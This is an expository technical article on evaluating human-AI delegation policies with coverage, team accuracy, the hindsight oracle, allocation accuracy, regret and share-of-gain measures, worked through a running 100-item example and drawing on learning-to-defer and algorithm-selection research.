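# Oracle allocation and coverage-accuracy curves for evaluating human-AI delegation policies

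## Dividing items between a person and an AI, and the data needed to score the division

Many jobs consist of many separate decisions of the same kind. A radiologist reads scans, a moderator rules on posts, and a loan officer accepts or declines applications. Once an AI system can make the same decisions, an organisation can send some items to the person and the rest to the AI. An item is one case to decide, such as one scan or one post. Dividing items this way is called delegation, and a delegation policy is any rule or person that decides, for each item, whether the human or the AI answers alone.

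People and AI systems tend to make different mistakes. Even an AI that is more accurate overall will get some items wrong that a person would get right, so dividing the items between them can produce higher accuracy than either would achieve alone, or lower accuracy than both if the division is bad. Researchers therefore want to score the division separately from the skill of the two parties. They usually compare it with an oracle, a hypothetical allocation that gives each item to a party that gets it right, if either does.

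### Delegation and advice

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, distinguish delegation from two other ways of using human and machine judgement together. By far the most popular is AI assistance, or advice, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides, as when a radiologist looks at a computer's reading of a scan before writing the report. In combination, both parties answer and a formula merges the two answers. One group used this method to identify supernovae from volunteers' votes and a neural network's output. In delegation, only one party's answer counts, and the other party need not look at the item. Online content moderation often works this way. A model catches the posts that obviously break the rules, and the ambiguous ones go to a human moderator who can take cultural context into account.

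*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) favours delegation over AI advice. In the earlier studies it cites, people relied too heavily on the AI when it was wrong, and people with advice rarely did better than the human or the AI alone. Delegation avoids this over-reliance, but nobody checks the items sent to the AI, so nobody notices when it gets one wrong.

The difference matters for measurement because a person who has seen advice may give an answer that matches neither their unaided answer nor the AI's. Researchers can therefore find out how well advised people do only by advising some people and observing the results. Under delegation, the final answer on each item is either the person's or the AI's, and researchers can collect both beforehand. They can then calculate what any policy would have scored, including policies nobody has used.

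The person may choose which items go to the AI. In experiments described in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, some participants had a button labelled "Delegate this question to the AI" next to each image they had to classify. If they pressed it, the AI's answer counted as theirs, though they never saw it. The AI can also choose, which Fügener, Grahl and colleagues call inversion. Their image classifier scored how likely its best answer was to be correct, and images with a low score went to a human. Or a separate rule can choose without answering anything itself. Mozannar and colleagues call such a rule a rejector, and train one to decide, for each chest X-ray, whether the classifier or the radiologist should say if the patient has pneumonia. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*,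 call it a router, and have in mind work such as pricing offers and assessing microloan applications, where either party could act alone.

In all these arrangements, the chooser decides who handles an item before seeing the other party's answer. A chooser who saw both answers first would be combining them, which is a different and easier task.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea began with machines that read characters. In papers of 1957 and 1970, Chow gave these machines a reject option, which let them decline to classify characters they were likely to misread. In a data-entry office, a typist would then key in the rejected characters. The 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rejection rule and a general relation between error rate and rejection rate.

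Chow's solutions applied where the underlying probabilities were fully known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a system could guarantee when it had to learn from a limited sample. They used the term selective classification (selective prediction is the broader term) and described each system by its coverage, the share of items it answers, and its error rate on those items. Neither measure depends on what happens to an item after the system declines it.

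In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) train a model that either makes a prediction or outputs PASS, which leaves the case to an outside decision-maker. Older training methods applied a fixed penalty to every rejection. *Predict Responsibly* instead uses the decision-maker's own loss on that item, so the older method is the special case in which the decision-maker is equally good on every item.

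Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on the non-pigmented kind. A model with an ordinary reject option would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues called their approach learning to defer, a name now used for any method that trains a system to decide which items to answer and which to pass to a human.

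In their tests, the researchers simulated the human with a second classifier that had one extra piece of information, because decisions by real doctors or judges were hard to obtain and evaluate. In later experiments, such as those of Fügener and colleagues, real people did the delegating.

### Three columns of data

To score a division, a researcher needs, for every item, a correct label and answers from both the human and the AI, each given without seeing the other's. The researcher collects all the answers first and then applies the policy to them. This can be called a parallel-answers design.

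In Fügener and colleagues' inversion condition, where the AI delegates to the person, the 146 participants classified all 100 images, as did the group working alone. The researchers afterwards paired each participant with the AI and worked out which images the AI would have handed over. Participants who had a delegate button never classified the images they delegated, so we can't know whether they would have got them right. Logs from a system already in use are incomplete in the same way, because they record only the chosen party's answer. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) treats the missing answer as an unobserved potential outcome, the result that the opposite choice would have produced.

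The AI's column is usually the easier one to fill, since developers can run the model on every item at little cost. The human column requires people to work through items they would never see in practice. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this makes the data expensive, and their benchmark datasets are correspondingly small. Those in which people answered separately from whoever supplied the labels range from about 1,000 items, on whether criminal defendants would reoffend, to 10,000 small photographs.

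The label must also come from a source other than the person being tested. For a chest X-ray, Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking the label from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the human answer from a single radiologist who had no part in that consensus. If the same radiologist supplied both, the human would automatically score 100% and no item could count in the AI's favour. One of their own datasets, on hate speech, has a milder form of this problem. Its label is the consensus of several annotators and its human answer is drawn at random from the same annotations, which probably raises the human's score a little.

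The researcher only needs to record the person's answer and whether it was right, not how the person reached it. This is enough even when the person knows things that no system has on file, as a doctor may after looking after the same patient for years.

### Four outcomes

Each item then falls into one of four groups. Suppose that 100 items turn out like this:

| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
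|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| **AI wrong** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The AI alone scores 80 and the human alone scores 65. On 65 items, called ties, it makes no difference who answers because both are right (55) or both are wrong (10). On the other 35, called decisive items, exactly one party is right, so the allocation determines the result. In terms of accuracy, the only reason to keep the human involved is the 10 items that only the human gets right.

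The totals alone are not enough to identify those 10 items. If the AI scores 80 and the human scores 65, both could be right on 65 items, only the AI on 15, and neither on 20. The human is then never right where the AI is wrong, so no division can beat the AI working alone. At the other extreme, both could be right on 45 items, only the AI on 35, and only the human on 20, so a perfect division would get all 100 right. Calculating how much delegation would gain therefore requires matching the answers item by item. Separate published accuracy figures for a model and a group of doctors are not enough, even when both come from the same scans.

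### Coverage, deferral rate and team accuracy

Coverage is the share of items the AI handles. The deferral rate is the share the human handles, so it equals one minus coverage. Team accuracy is the share of all items that end up with a correct answer, whoever gave it. For *n* items it is

$$\text{team accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,c_i\,a_i + (1-c_i)\,h_i\,\big]$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the AI handles item $i$ and 0 if the human does, $a_i$ is 1 if the AI's answer is right, and $h_i$ is 1 if the human's answer is right. Coverage is the average of the $c_i$. Mozannar and colleagues report the system error, which is one minus team accuracy.

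Coverage measures how much of the work the AI does, but not whether the AI gets the right items. Suppose two policies each give the AI 70 of the 100 items in the table, so both have a coverage of 70% and a deferral rate of 30%. The first gives the AI 22 of the 25 items that only the AI gets right, and gives the human 8 of the 10 that only the human gets right. With the 55 items that both get right, its team accuracy is 85%. The second gives the AI only 15 of those 25 items and the human only 2 of those 10, so its team accuracy is 72%, below the 80% the AI would score alone.

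Most published results are curves of accuracy against the division of work, but authors draw the horizontal axis in opposite directions. Mozannar and colleagues plot team accuracy against coverage, which puts the human alone at the left and the AI alone at the right. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) plots it against the deferral rate, which puts the model alone at the left and the expert alone at the right. (The expert in its experiments is a second neural network, usually a larger one.) For the 100 items above, the first kind of plot would run from 65% on the left to 80% on the right, and the second from 80% to 65%. El-Yaniv and Wiener's diagram has the error rate on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical axis.

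Papers also differ in their terms and notation. Mozannar and colleagues' coverage constraint caps the share of items that go to the human, while Palomba and colleagues' target coverage sets a minimum share for the model. The two can express the same limit, since allowing the human at most 30% of the items means giving the AI at least 70%. Fügener and colleagues report a delegation rate, the share of people who passed a given image to the AI. Averaged over all images, this rate is coverage, but if the AI were the one delegating, "delegation rate" would naturally mean the deferral rate. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's notation, a value of 1 for the function *g* means that the model answers, but in Palomba and colleagues' it means that the human does. If it is unclear which end of a team accuracy curve is full coverage, the quickest check is to find the end that matches the AI's accuracy when working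 alone.

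## The oracle allocation, allocation accuracy and regret

In the example table, the AI alone gets 80 of the 100 items right and the human alone gets 65. A policy that gets 84 right beats both, but that figure doesn't show whether a better division of the items could have reached 85 or 100. The hindsight oracle provides this upper limit. It is the best allocation that someone could draw up after seeing every label and every answer. It is only useful for scoring, because anyone who already had the labels would need neither the human nor the AI.

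### What the oracle scores

With $a_i$ equal to 1 when the AI is right on item $i$ and $h_i$ equal to 1 when the human is, the oracle gets an item right whenever at least one of the two equals 1:

$$\text{oracle accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(a_i, h_i)$$

The oracle allocation fails only on items that both parties get wrong. There are 10 of those in the example, so the oracle scores 90%. Its 90 correct answers are the AI's 80 plus the 10 that only the human gets right, or equivalently the human's 65 plus the 25 that only the AI gets right.

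The oracle allocation has different names in different fields. Fügener and colleagues call it the ex-post optimal combination. On their image task it reached 89.9%, compared with 77.0% for the AI alone and an average of 71.7% for people alone. Researchers in algorithm selection, which picks one of several solvers for each problem instance, call it the virtual best solver. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) traces the idea to Kuncheva's earlier work on combining classifiers and states an accuracy limit for a pool of any size. If the final answer always comes from a member of the pool, accuracy cannot exceed one minus the rate at which all members are wrong together. The limit applies to majority votes as well as to routers, which pick one model for each query.

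The oracle's accuracy depends on how much the human's and the AI's errors overlap. If their errors in the example were independent, both would be wrong on about 7 items (20% of 35%) instead of 10, and the oracle would score 93%. For one human and one AI, the two accuracies and the correlation between their errors determine the oracle's accuracy exactly. Chen proves that in a pool of three or more, the correlations between pairs of members do not determine how often everyone fails at once.

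Adding a party never lowers the oracle score, so scores from pools of different sizes are not comparable. On 130 multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions, the best of Chen's 52 language models scored 84.6%, but the oracle scored 100% because at least one model answered each question correctly. When an experiment has many participants, pairing each one separately with the AI and averaging the results gives the oracle score for one person and one AI. Crediting an item whenever any participant got it right gives a higher score that does not describe any actual pair.

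Some researchers calculate the oracle's accuracy before building a router. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) describes a pilot project with 14 language models that would train a router only if the oracle beat the best single model by at least 5 percentage points. The oracle got 274 of 294 items right and the best model got 245, a gap of 9.86 points, which met the threshold. A gap of one point would have been a good reason to stop, but a large gap is weaker evidence that a router is worth training. The oracle gets credit for lucky guesses too, and, as *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out, a large gap shows that the pool contains the right answers but not that any rule could find them beforehand.

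Many different allocations achieve the oracle's accuracy. In the example, the AI must handle the 25 items that only it gets right, and the human must handle the 10 that only the human gets right, but the other 65 can go to either. So 90% accuracy is achievable at any coverage from 25% to 90%. Outside that range even a perfect chooser is less accurate, so a policy with a tight limit on human time needs to be compared with a perfect chooser at the same coverage.

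### Allocation accuracy and regret

Allocation accuracy is the share of decisive items that a policy gives to the party that gets them right. Regret is the oracle's accuracy minus the policy's team accuracy. A short identity connects them:

$$\text{regret} = \text{share of items that are decisive} \times (1 - \text{allocation accuracy})$$

To prove it, compare the oracle with the policy one item at a time. On a tie, the two score the same. On a decisive item the oracle scores 1, and the policy scores 1 if it picked the right party and 0 if it did not. The oracle is therefore ahead by exactly one item for each decisive item that the policy misallocates. If $D$ of the $n$ items are decisive and the policy misallocates $M$ of them, then

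$$\text{regret} = \frac{M}{n} = \frac{D}{n}\times\frac{M}{D}$$

and $M/D$ is one minus the allocation accuracy.

Suppose a policy gives the human 20 of the 100 items and the AI the other 80, as follows:

| | Given to the human | Given to the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the human is right** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Only the AI is right** | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| **Tie** | 12 | 53 | 65 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

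The team gets 84 items right, of which 55 are items both parties would get right, 6 are items only the human would, and 23 are items only the AI would. Regret is 90 minus 84, or 6 points, because 4 items should have gone to the human and 2 to the AI. Allocation accuracy is 29 out of 35, or 83%. The identity gives the same regret, since 35% times 6/35 is 6%.

Counting from the AI's score is quicker. Sending 20 items to the human gains 6 right answers and loses 2, which raises the score from 80 to 84. The other 12 items are ties, which take up the human's time without changing the score.

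The identity also shows why both measures are worth reporting. With an allocation accuracy of 83%, team accuracy would be less than 2 points below the oracle's if only 10 items in 100 were decisive, and about 10 points below if 60 were. Regret measures how much accuracy is lost to misallocations on a particular set of items, but it depends heavily on the share of decisive items. Allocation accuracy removes that dependence, so it is better for comparing how well two choosers choose when they worked on different items.

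Algorithm selection already has a per-item version of regret. *ASlib* (2015), a benchmark library for the field, averages a "misclassification penalty", the difference on each instance between the chosen algorithm's performance and the best algorithm's. The virtual best solver's penalty is zero by definition. When performance means running time, one bad choice may add a second and another an hour. When answers are simply right or wrong, every bad choice loses exactly one item, so regret here can be computed by counting bad choices.

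Other papers measure regret against other benchmarks. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that make decisions in sequence and learn as they go, and it defines regret in two ways. The first adds up a system's costs over all rounds and subtracts the cost of the best single routing rule, picked in hindsight. That rule may send different kinds of item to different experts, but it cannot change between rounds, so it is easier to match than an oracle that chooses separately for each item after seeing the answers. The second compares the system's expected costs with those of an oracle that must choose before seeing any answers. A regret of 3 points could therefore be impressive or poor, depending on the benchmark.

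### Ties and one-sided policies

Allocation accuracy is easy to inflate, for example by counting ties as correct because the policy did nothing wrong with them. The policy above would then score 94 out of 100 (29 correct allocations plus 65 ties) instead of 29 out of 35. The 94% is a legitimate number, equal to one minus the regret, but most of it comes from ties, where the choice of party makes no difference. A policy that sent every decisive item to the wrong party would still score 65%. The ties counted as successes would also include the 10 items that the team is certain to get wrong.

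Treating every AI error as an item that should have gone to the human distorts the score in the opposite direction. In the example, this makes 20 such items instead of 10, and it penalises a policy for giving the AI items that the human would also have got wrong. Excluding ties from the score avoids both problems, provided the researcher also states how many there were.

Even without ties, the score has a misleading baseline. Of the 35 decisive items, 25 favour the AI, so sending everything to the AI gives an allocation accuracy of 25/35, or 71%. The policy's 83% should be compared with that 71%, not with the 50% a reader might expect from guessing. The baseline rises as the AI's advantage over the human grows. If 32 of the 35 decisive items favoured the AI, sending everything to the AI would score 91%.

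The remedy is to report two percentages separately: the percentage of items only the human gets right that went to the human, and the percentage of items only the AI gets right that went to the AI. Averaging them gives a balanced score. Always using the AI and always using the human both score 50%, and random allocation scores 50% on average, whatever share of the items the AI receives. The table compares several allocations of the same 100 items, including the two from earlier that each gave the human 30.

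| Allocation | Only-human items given to the human | Only-AI items given to the AI | Allocation accuracy | Balanced average | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the AI | 0 of 10 | 25 of 25 | 71% | 50% | 80% |
| Everything to the human | 10 of 10 | 0 of 25 | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| 20 items to the human | 6 of 10 | 23 of 25 | 83% | 76% | 84% |
| 30 items to the human, well chosen | 8 of 10 | 22 of 25 | 86% | 84% | 85% |
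| 30 items to the human, badly chosen | 2 of 10 | 15 of 25 | 49% | 40% | 72% |
| Overcautious policy | 10 of 10 | 15 of 25 | 71% | 80% | 80% |
| Hindsight oracle | 10 of 10 | 25 of 25 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The policy that sends 30 badly chosen items to the human scores below 50% on the balanced average, so it did worse than chance at telling the two kinds of decisive item apart. The overcautious policy sends the human every item that only the human gets right, but also 10 that only the AI gets right. Its balanced average of 80% is higher than the 76% of the policy that sends 20 items to the human, yet its team accuracy is 4 points lower and no better than using the AI for everything. The balanced average is a fair measure of discrimination but a poor guide to which policy to use, because it gives the 10 items that only the human gets right as much weight as the 25 that only the AI gets right.

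Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, also separate the two directions, but they group disagreements by whose answer prevailed. Their Human Correction condition holds if the human is right more often than not when the final answer follows the human over the AI. Algorithmic Correction is the same condition with the roles reversed. They prove that if the pair always keeps an answer that the human and AI share, it is more accurate than either alone exactly when both conditions hold.

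Delegation always satisfies that proviso, and the policy with 20 items shows why the result is true. Of the decisive items it gives to the human, the human gets 6 right and 2 wrong, so the policy beats the AI. Of those it gives to the AI, the AI gets 23 right and 4 wrong, so the policy also beats the human. When the AI is more accurate than the human, only Human Correction needs checking, because any policy that beats the AI also beats the human.

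Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians made a yes-or-no diagnosis on their own, saw the output of a real or simulated AI, and then gave a final diagnosis. This is advice rather than delegation, but when the clinician and the AI first disagreed, exactly one of them was still right. In three of the seven datasets, the final diagnoses were more accurate than both the clinicians' first diagnoses and the AI's. To explain the other four, the paper proposes a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI gradually makes people less willing to correct it.

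The paper's counts suggest instead that clinicians lost accuracy mainly by holding on to their own wrong answers, which is the opposite of relying too much on a strong AI. In the study of knee scans, clinicians ended with the right diagnosis in 202 of the 223 cases that only they had got right at first, but in only 46 of the 284 that only the AI had got right. The pattern was similar in the other three studies, where clinicians kept about 85% of their own correct answers and accepted 34% to 41% of the AI's. Combining the knee-scan counts into a single score (248 of 507, or 49%) would hide how rarely clinicians adopted the AI's correct answers.

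### The share of the oracle's gain

An organisation that doesn't want to divide the work can give all of it to the better party. The useful question is then how much of the possible improvement over that arrangement a policy delivers:

$$\text{share of gain captured} = \frac{\text{team accuracy} - \text{better party's accuracy}}{\text{oracle accuracy} - \text{better party's accuracy}}$$

For the policy that sends 20 items to the human, this share is (84 − 80) / (90 − 80), or 40%. The denominator is always the size of the smaller of the two groups of decisive items, here the 10 that only the human gets right. The share also equals 1 − (regret / denominator), which here is 1 − 6/10.

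The measure is standard in algorithm selection, where the better party is called the "single best solver". According to the survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), leading selectors for combinatorial problems had closed between 25% and 96% of the gap between that solver and the oracle. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) instead reports the share of the gap that remains. On that scale, 0 is perfect, the example policy scores 0.6, and a score above 1 is worse than always using the single best solver.

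On the first version, that last case appears as a negative share. When Fügener and colleagues let people delegate images to the AI, average accuracy was 74.0%, 3 points below the AI alone. The oracle's gain over the AI was 12.9 points, so the people captured about −23% of it. When the AI delegated to people, accuracy was 87.0% and the share about 78%. (Both shares are approximate, because the oracle figure comes from a separate group of participants who worked without delegation.)

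Negative shares can be much larger in magnitude than positive ones. No policy can score above 100%, but a policy that misallocated every decisive item in the example would get 55 items right and score −250%. An average of shares over several datasets can therefore be negative because the policy failed on one of them, even if it did well on the others.

The share is also unstable when there is little to gain. If only 2 items in 100 needed the human, a single item would move the share by 50 percentage points. Chen's routers chose among 15 language models on a mixture of mostly easy benchmarks, where the oracle beat the best single model by only 4.4 points. A simple trained router scored 90.6% against the best model's 90.1%, which was 9% of the possible gain, with a 95% confidence interval from −67% to 50%. Two stronger routers had shares of −9% and −127%. A fourth, a language model that read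 each query along with a summary of every model's strengths, sent all the queries to the best single model, so its share was 0%. Because the possible gain was so small, the −127% was a loss of only around 6 points of accuracy, so reports of the share should give the difference in points as well.

The choice of reference party also matters. The algorithm selection competitions identified the single best solver on training instances, whereas *ASlib* picks the one that did best on the full dataset. Choosing the reference party on the same items used for scoring favours whichever party got lucky on those items. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, the best single model even changed with the scoring rule. A human and an AI with nearly equal accuracy could easily swap ranks from one sample to the next, so it is safer to choose the reference party in advance, using other data.

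Finally, the share has to be calculated from totals rather than averaged over items. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) tests selectors that choose a solver for each instance of a route-planning problem. Under a ten-second limit, with solvers scored by rank, one selector closed an average of 44% of the gap per instance, excluding ties. Its share calculated from totals was −1.8%, slightly worse than always using the single best solver. When the single best solver matches the oracle on an instance, the per-instance share is undefined because its denominator is zero. A selector can do worse than the single best solver on these instances but not better, so an average that omits them leaves out losses.

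The same thing would happen in the running example if a researcher looked only at the 10 items where the human could improve on the AI. The policy gave the human 6 of them, so the share would appear to be 60%. The true share is 40%, because the policy also gave the human 2 items that the AI would have got right.

### Combined answers can exceed the oracle

The 90% limit in the example holds only if each final answer is either the human's or the AI's, unchanged. If the human and the AI combine their information, they may solve some of the 10 items that both would get wrong alone.

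*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this matters greatly. Two yes-or-no facts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, determine which of four classes a patient belongs to. The AI sees only $x_1$, which might summarize the patient's vital signs, while the doctor sees only $x_2$, which might come from talking to the patient about their medical history.

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
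|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | class 0 | class 1 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | class 2 | class 3 |

Each party can rule out two of the four classes and has to guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. A deferral rule based on $x_1$ also scores 50%, because whichever party it selects has a 50% chance of being right. If the doctor tells the AI the value of $x_2$, the AI can look up the class in the table and scores 100%.

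If both parties guess at random and independently, both are wrong in a quarter of cases, so the hindsight oracle scores 75%. This is higher than any usable deferral rule can reach, because the oracle can pick whichever guess happened to be right, but well below what the parties could achieve by sharing what they know.

The 50% limit on deferral rules depends on the guesses being random. If the doctor always chose the lower-numbered of the two remaining classes, the doctor would be right on every patient with $x_1 = 0$ and wrong on all the others. A rule with access to $x_1$ could then send the first group to the doctor and leave the second to the AI, for a total accuracy of 75%. Deferral can exploit a party's habits in this way, but in this case it still cannot combine the doctor's information with the AI's.

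Pugnana and colleagues also simulated the problem with 4,000 noisy data points, in three versions that made one party or the other more accurate. An oracle that used the correct prediction whenever there was one still had limited accuracy in all three, and only a predictor with both pieces of information could classify perfectly. They propose "learning to ask", in which a system learns when to ask the human for information and a second, "enriched" model uses that information to produce the answer. Learning to defer is the special case in which the human supplies an answer and the enriched model repeats it.

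In their test on about 4,400 real chest X-rays, the benefit of learning to ask depended on what information the enriched model received. The task was to say whether a patient was free of four conditions, and at least three physicians had examined each image. When the enriched model received only a simulated expert's verdict of healthy or not healthy, learning to ask did no better than learning to defer, and both barely beat the expert alone. When it received the proportion of physicians who had reported each condition, accuracy rose by up to about 5% over learning to defer. The largest gain came when the AI handled only 10% of the images without asking.

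This comparison somewhat favors learning to ask. The proportions pool the opinions of several physicians, while the deferral system could use only a single simulated verdict drawn from them, so some of the gain may come from consulting more doctors. The gain also required a lot of human effort, as the combined system beat both the expert and the AI alone only when it asked for help on at least 95% of the images.

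A system can also improve on an expert's answer without any extra information from the expert. Montreuil and colleagues describe a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature accurately but always forecasts too high. Its raw forecasts may not be worth buying, but a system that has learned the size of the error can subtract it to get a good forecast. A router that has to use the forecast unchanged can't do this, even if it knows the problem's statistics perfectly. In tests on four streams of data, their correcting system had a lower total loss, counting both errors and fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

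*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also notes that when there are more than two options, a human and an AI may settle on one that neither first proposed. The clinical data of Campagner and colleagues include cases in which the clinician and the AI were both wrong at first. The final diagnosis was right in 10 of 14 such cases in a study of spinal X-rays, and in 245 of 1,371 in a study of colonoscopy video clips.

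Advice also carries the risk that a clinician may have second thoughts and abandon a right answer that the AI shares, which cannot happen under delegation. In the spinal X-ray study this happened in 16 of 177 cases, outnumbering the 10 rescues. The clinicians could in principle have beaten the oracle, but none of the seven groups even matched it. An oracle choosing between the clinicians' first answers and the AI's would have beaten their final diagnoses by about 7 points in the two studies with the smallest gaps, and by more in the rest.

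*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that found a similar pattern across 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but significantly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Collaboration helped more when the human was initially stronger, while human involvement often reduced performance when the AI was stronger.

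## How much of the gap to the oracle any policy could close

In the running example, the hindsight oracle gets 90 of the 100 items right and the policy that sends 20 items to the human gets 84. Those 6 points of regret could be there because the policy chooses badly, or because nobody could have known beforehand which items to move. The hindsight oracle's score isn't enough to tell which, because it includes every answer that was right by luck.

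### Luck in the hindsight oracle

Suppose a human and an AI each have an 80% chance of being right on every item, independently of each other, and nothing distinguishes one item from another. Every policy then has an expected accuracy of 80%, because whichever party gets an item has the same chance of being right. The oracle fails only when both parties are wrong, which happens on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items, so it scores 96%. No policy can close any of this 16-point gap, because it comes entirely from chance differences in which party is right on each item.

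The oracle can outscore the best policy even when the other party has no skill. If the same AI is paired with someone who guesses at random on four-option questions, the guesser gets a quarter of the AI's errors right. That raises the oracle's accuracy from 80% to 85%, but the best policy is still to ignore the guesser and score 80%.

The effect grows with the number of parties. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Teng-Ruei Chen, 2026) gives the example of ten language models that are each right 10% of the time. (A different Chen wrote *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) If the models' successes are independent, the oracle scores $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, but no router that picks one model in advance can exceed 10%.

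These figures assume independence. Teng-Ruei Chen shows that without this assumption, the parties' chances of getting an item right only confine the oracle's chance to a range, from the largest of their chances to the sum of them, capped at 100%.

### The best attainable rule

A fairer upper limit is the score of the best chooser without hindsight. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule such a chooser would follow. Let $x$ be everything the chooser can know about an item before anyone answers, and let $p_A(x)$ and $p_H(x)$ be the AI's and the human's chances of being right, given $x$. If $c(x)$ is 1 when the rule picks the AI and 0 when it picks the human, the expected team accuracy is

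$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,c(x)\,p_A(x) + (1-c(x))\,p_H(x)\,\big]$$

With no limit on the human's time, the choice on one item has no effect on the others, so the best rule maximises each term separately. It defers to the human when $p_H(x)$ exceeds $p_A(x)$ and otherwise uses the AI. Its accuracy is the average of the larger probability:

$$\text{best attainable accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p_A(x),\, p_H(x))\big]$$

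The hindsight oracle's formula looks similar, but it takes the larger of two outcomes instead of the larger of two chances.

The AI should keep a difficult item if the human would do even worse on it, as in the melanoma example. It should pass an item to the human if it has a 90% chance of getting it right and the human has a 97% chance.

Suppose the 100 items in the running example are images, and the chooser can see only whether each one is clear or blurred:

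| | Both right | Only AI right | Only human right | Both wrong | AI accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **75 clear images** | 46 | 23 | 2 | 4 | 92% | 64% |
| **25 blurred images** | 9 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 44% | 68% |
| **All 100** | 55 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 65% |

If we treat these frequencies as the true chances, the best rule gives the clear images to the AI, which gets 69 right, and the blurred ones to the human, who gets 17 right. The combined accuracy is 86%, 6 points above the AI alone and 4 points below the hindsight oracle.

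### Avoidable and unavoidable regret

Hindsight regret therefore has two parts:

$$\text{regret} = \underbrace{(\text{oracle} - \text{best attainable})}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{(\text{best attainable} - \text{policy})}_{\text{avoidable}}$$

Suppose the policy that scored 84% sent 20 of the 25 blurred images to the human and left the other five with the AI, including two that only the human would get right. Of its 6 points of regret, 2 were then avoidable and 4 were unavoidable. It gained 4 points over the AI, which is 40% of the hindsight oracle's gain but two-thirds of the 6 points that were attainable. Even the best rule misallocates 4 of the 35 decisive items, so no policy using this information can be expected to exceed 89% allocation accuracy.

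How much of the gap is unavoidable depends on what information the chooser has. If the chooser could also see what each image showed, some of the 4 points might become avoidable. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* proves that the best attainable gain lies between zero and the hindsight oracle's gain. It is zero when the same party is the better choice on every kind of item the chooser can recognise. It equals the oracle's gain only when, within each kind, one party is right on every item that either party gets right.

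A poor result from one router doesn't show how much of the gap any policy could close, because a better router might exist. In tests with eight language models on four benchmarks, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* found that the oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points. The best router that used only the question recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods and found that many levelled off at similar accuracies, far below the oracle. More training data, larger text encoders and further training added only 1.24 points on average. The most likely reason for the similar results is that the question alone contains too little information about which model will succeed, though these results don't prove it.

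### Estimating the two parts

The calculation with clear and blurred images pools similar items, so it needs only one answer per item from each party. It works when the categories are few and large. If every image had its own category, whichever party happened to be right would look certain to be right, and the estimated ceiling would equal the hindsight oracle's score.

Repeated answers to the same item avoid this problem. Teng-Ruei Chen used 30 stored responses from each of 11 language models to each of 1,198 questions from three benchmarks. The share of a model's responses to a question that are correct estimates its chance of answering that question correctly. A router that knew these chances exactly would pick the model with the highest chance for each question, so averaging the highest share for each question gives its score. The hindsight oracle's lead over that router is due to luck.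 Assuming independent responses, the lead was 0.4 percentage points on grade-school mathematics, 3.5 on competition mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science, where the oracle scored 87.8% and the router 82.7%. The models ran at a setting that makes responses vary little, so the lead due to luck would probably be larger at other settings.

With one response per question, every estimated chance is 0 or 1, so the estimate of luck is zero whatever its true value. Measuring this kind of luck in datasets with a single human answer per item therefore requires pooling items. On the science questions, the estimate was 3.6 points with five responses per model and 5.1 with thirty.

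Even with repeated answers, picking the larger of two noisy estimates favours whichever party was lucky. If the human and the AI are each right 80% of the time and each answers every item five times, the larger of their two shares of correct answers will average about 90%, although the true ceiling is 80%. With thirty answers each, it would still average about 84%. Overestimating the ceiling in this way makes some of the unavoidable regret look avoidable.

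One remedy is to pick the better party using half the answers and score that choice on the other half. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) did this for an oracle that chose how many answers a model should generate and vote on for each science problem. Splitting the answers lowered the oracle's score by 2.2 points for one model and 2.6 for another. The split estimate errs on the low side, because a choice based on only half the answers will sometimes be wrong.

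*The Capability Frontier* (2026) also corrects for this bias. An oracle that picks the model most likely to answer each query correctly made 54% fewer errors than the best single model, while one that chooses perfectly after seeing one answer from each model made 66% fewer. By that measure, roughly a fifth of the hindsight gain was luck. The attainable gain is smaller still, because no real router has each model's exact chance of success on each query.

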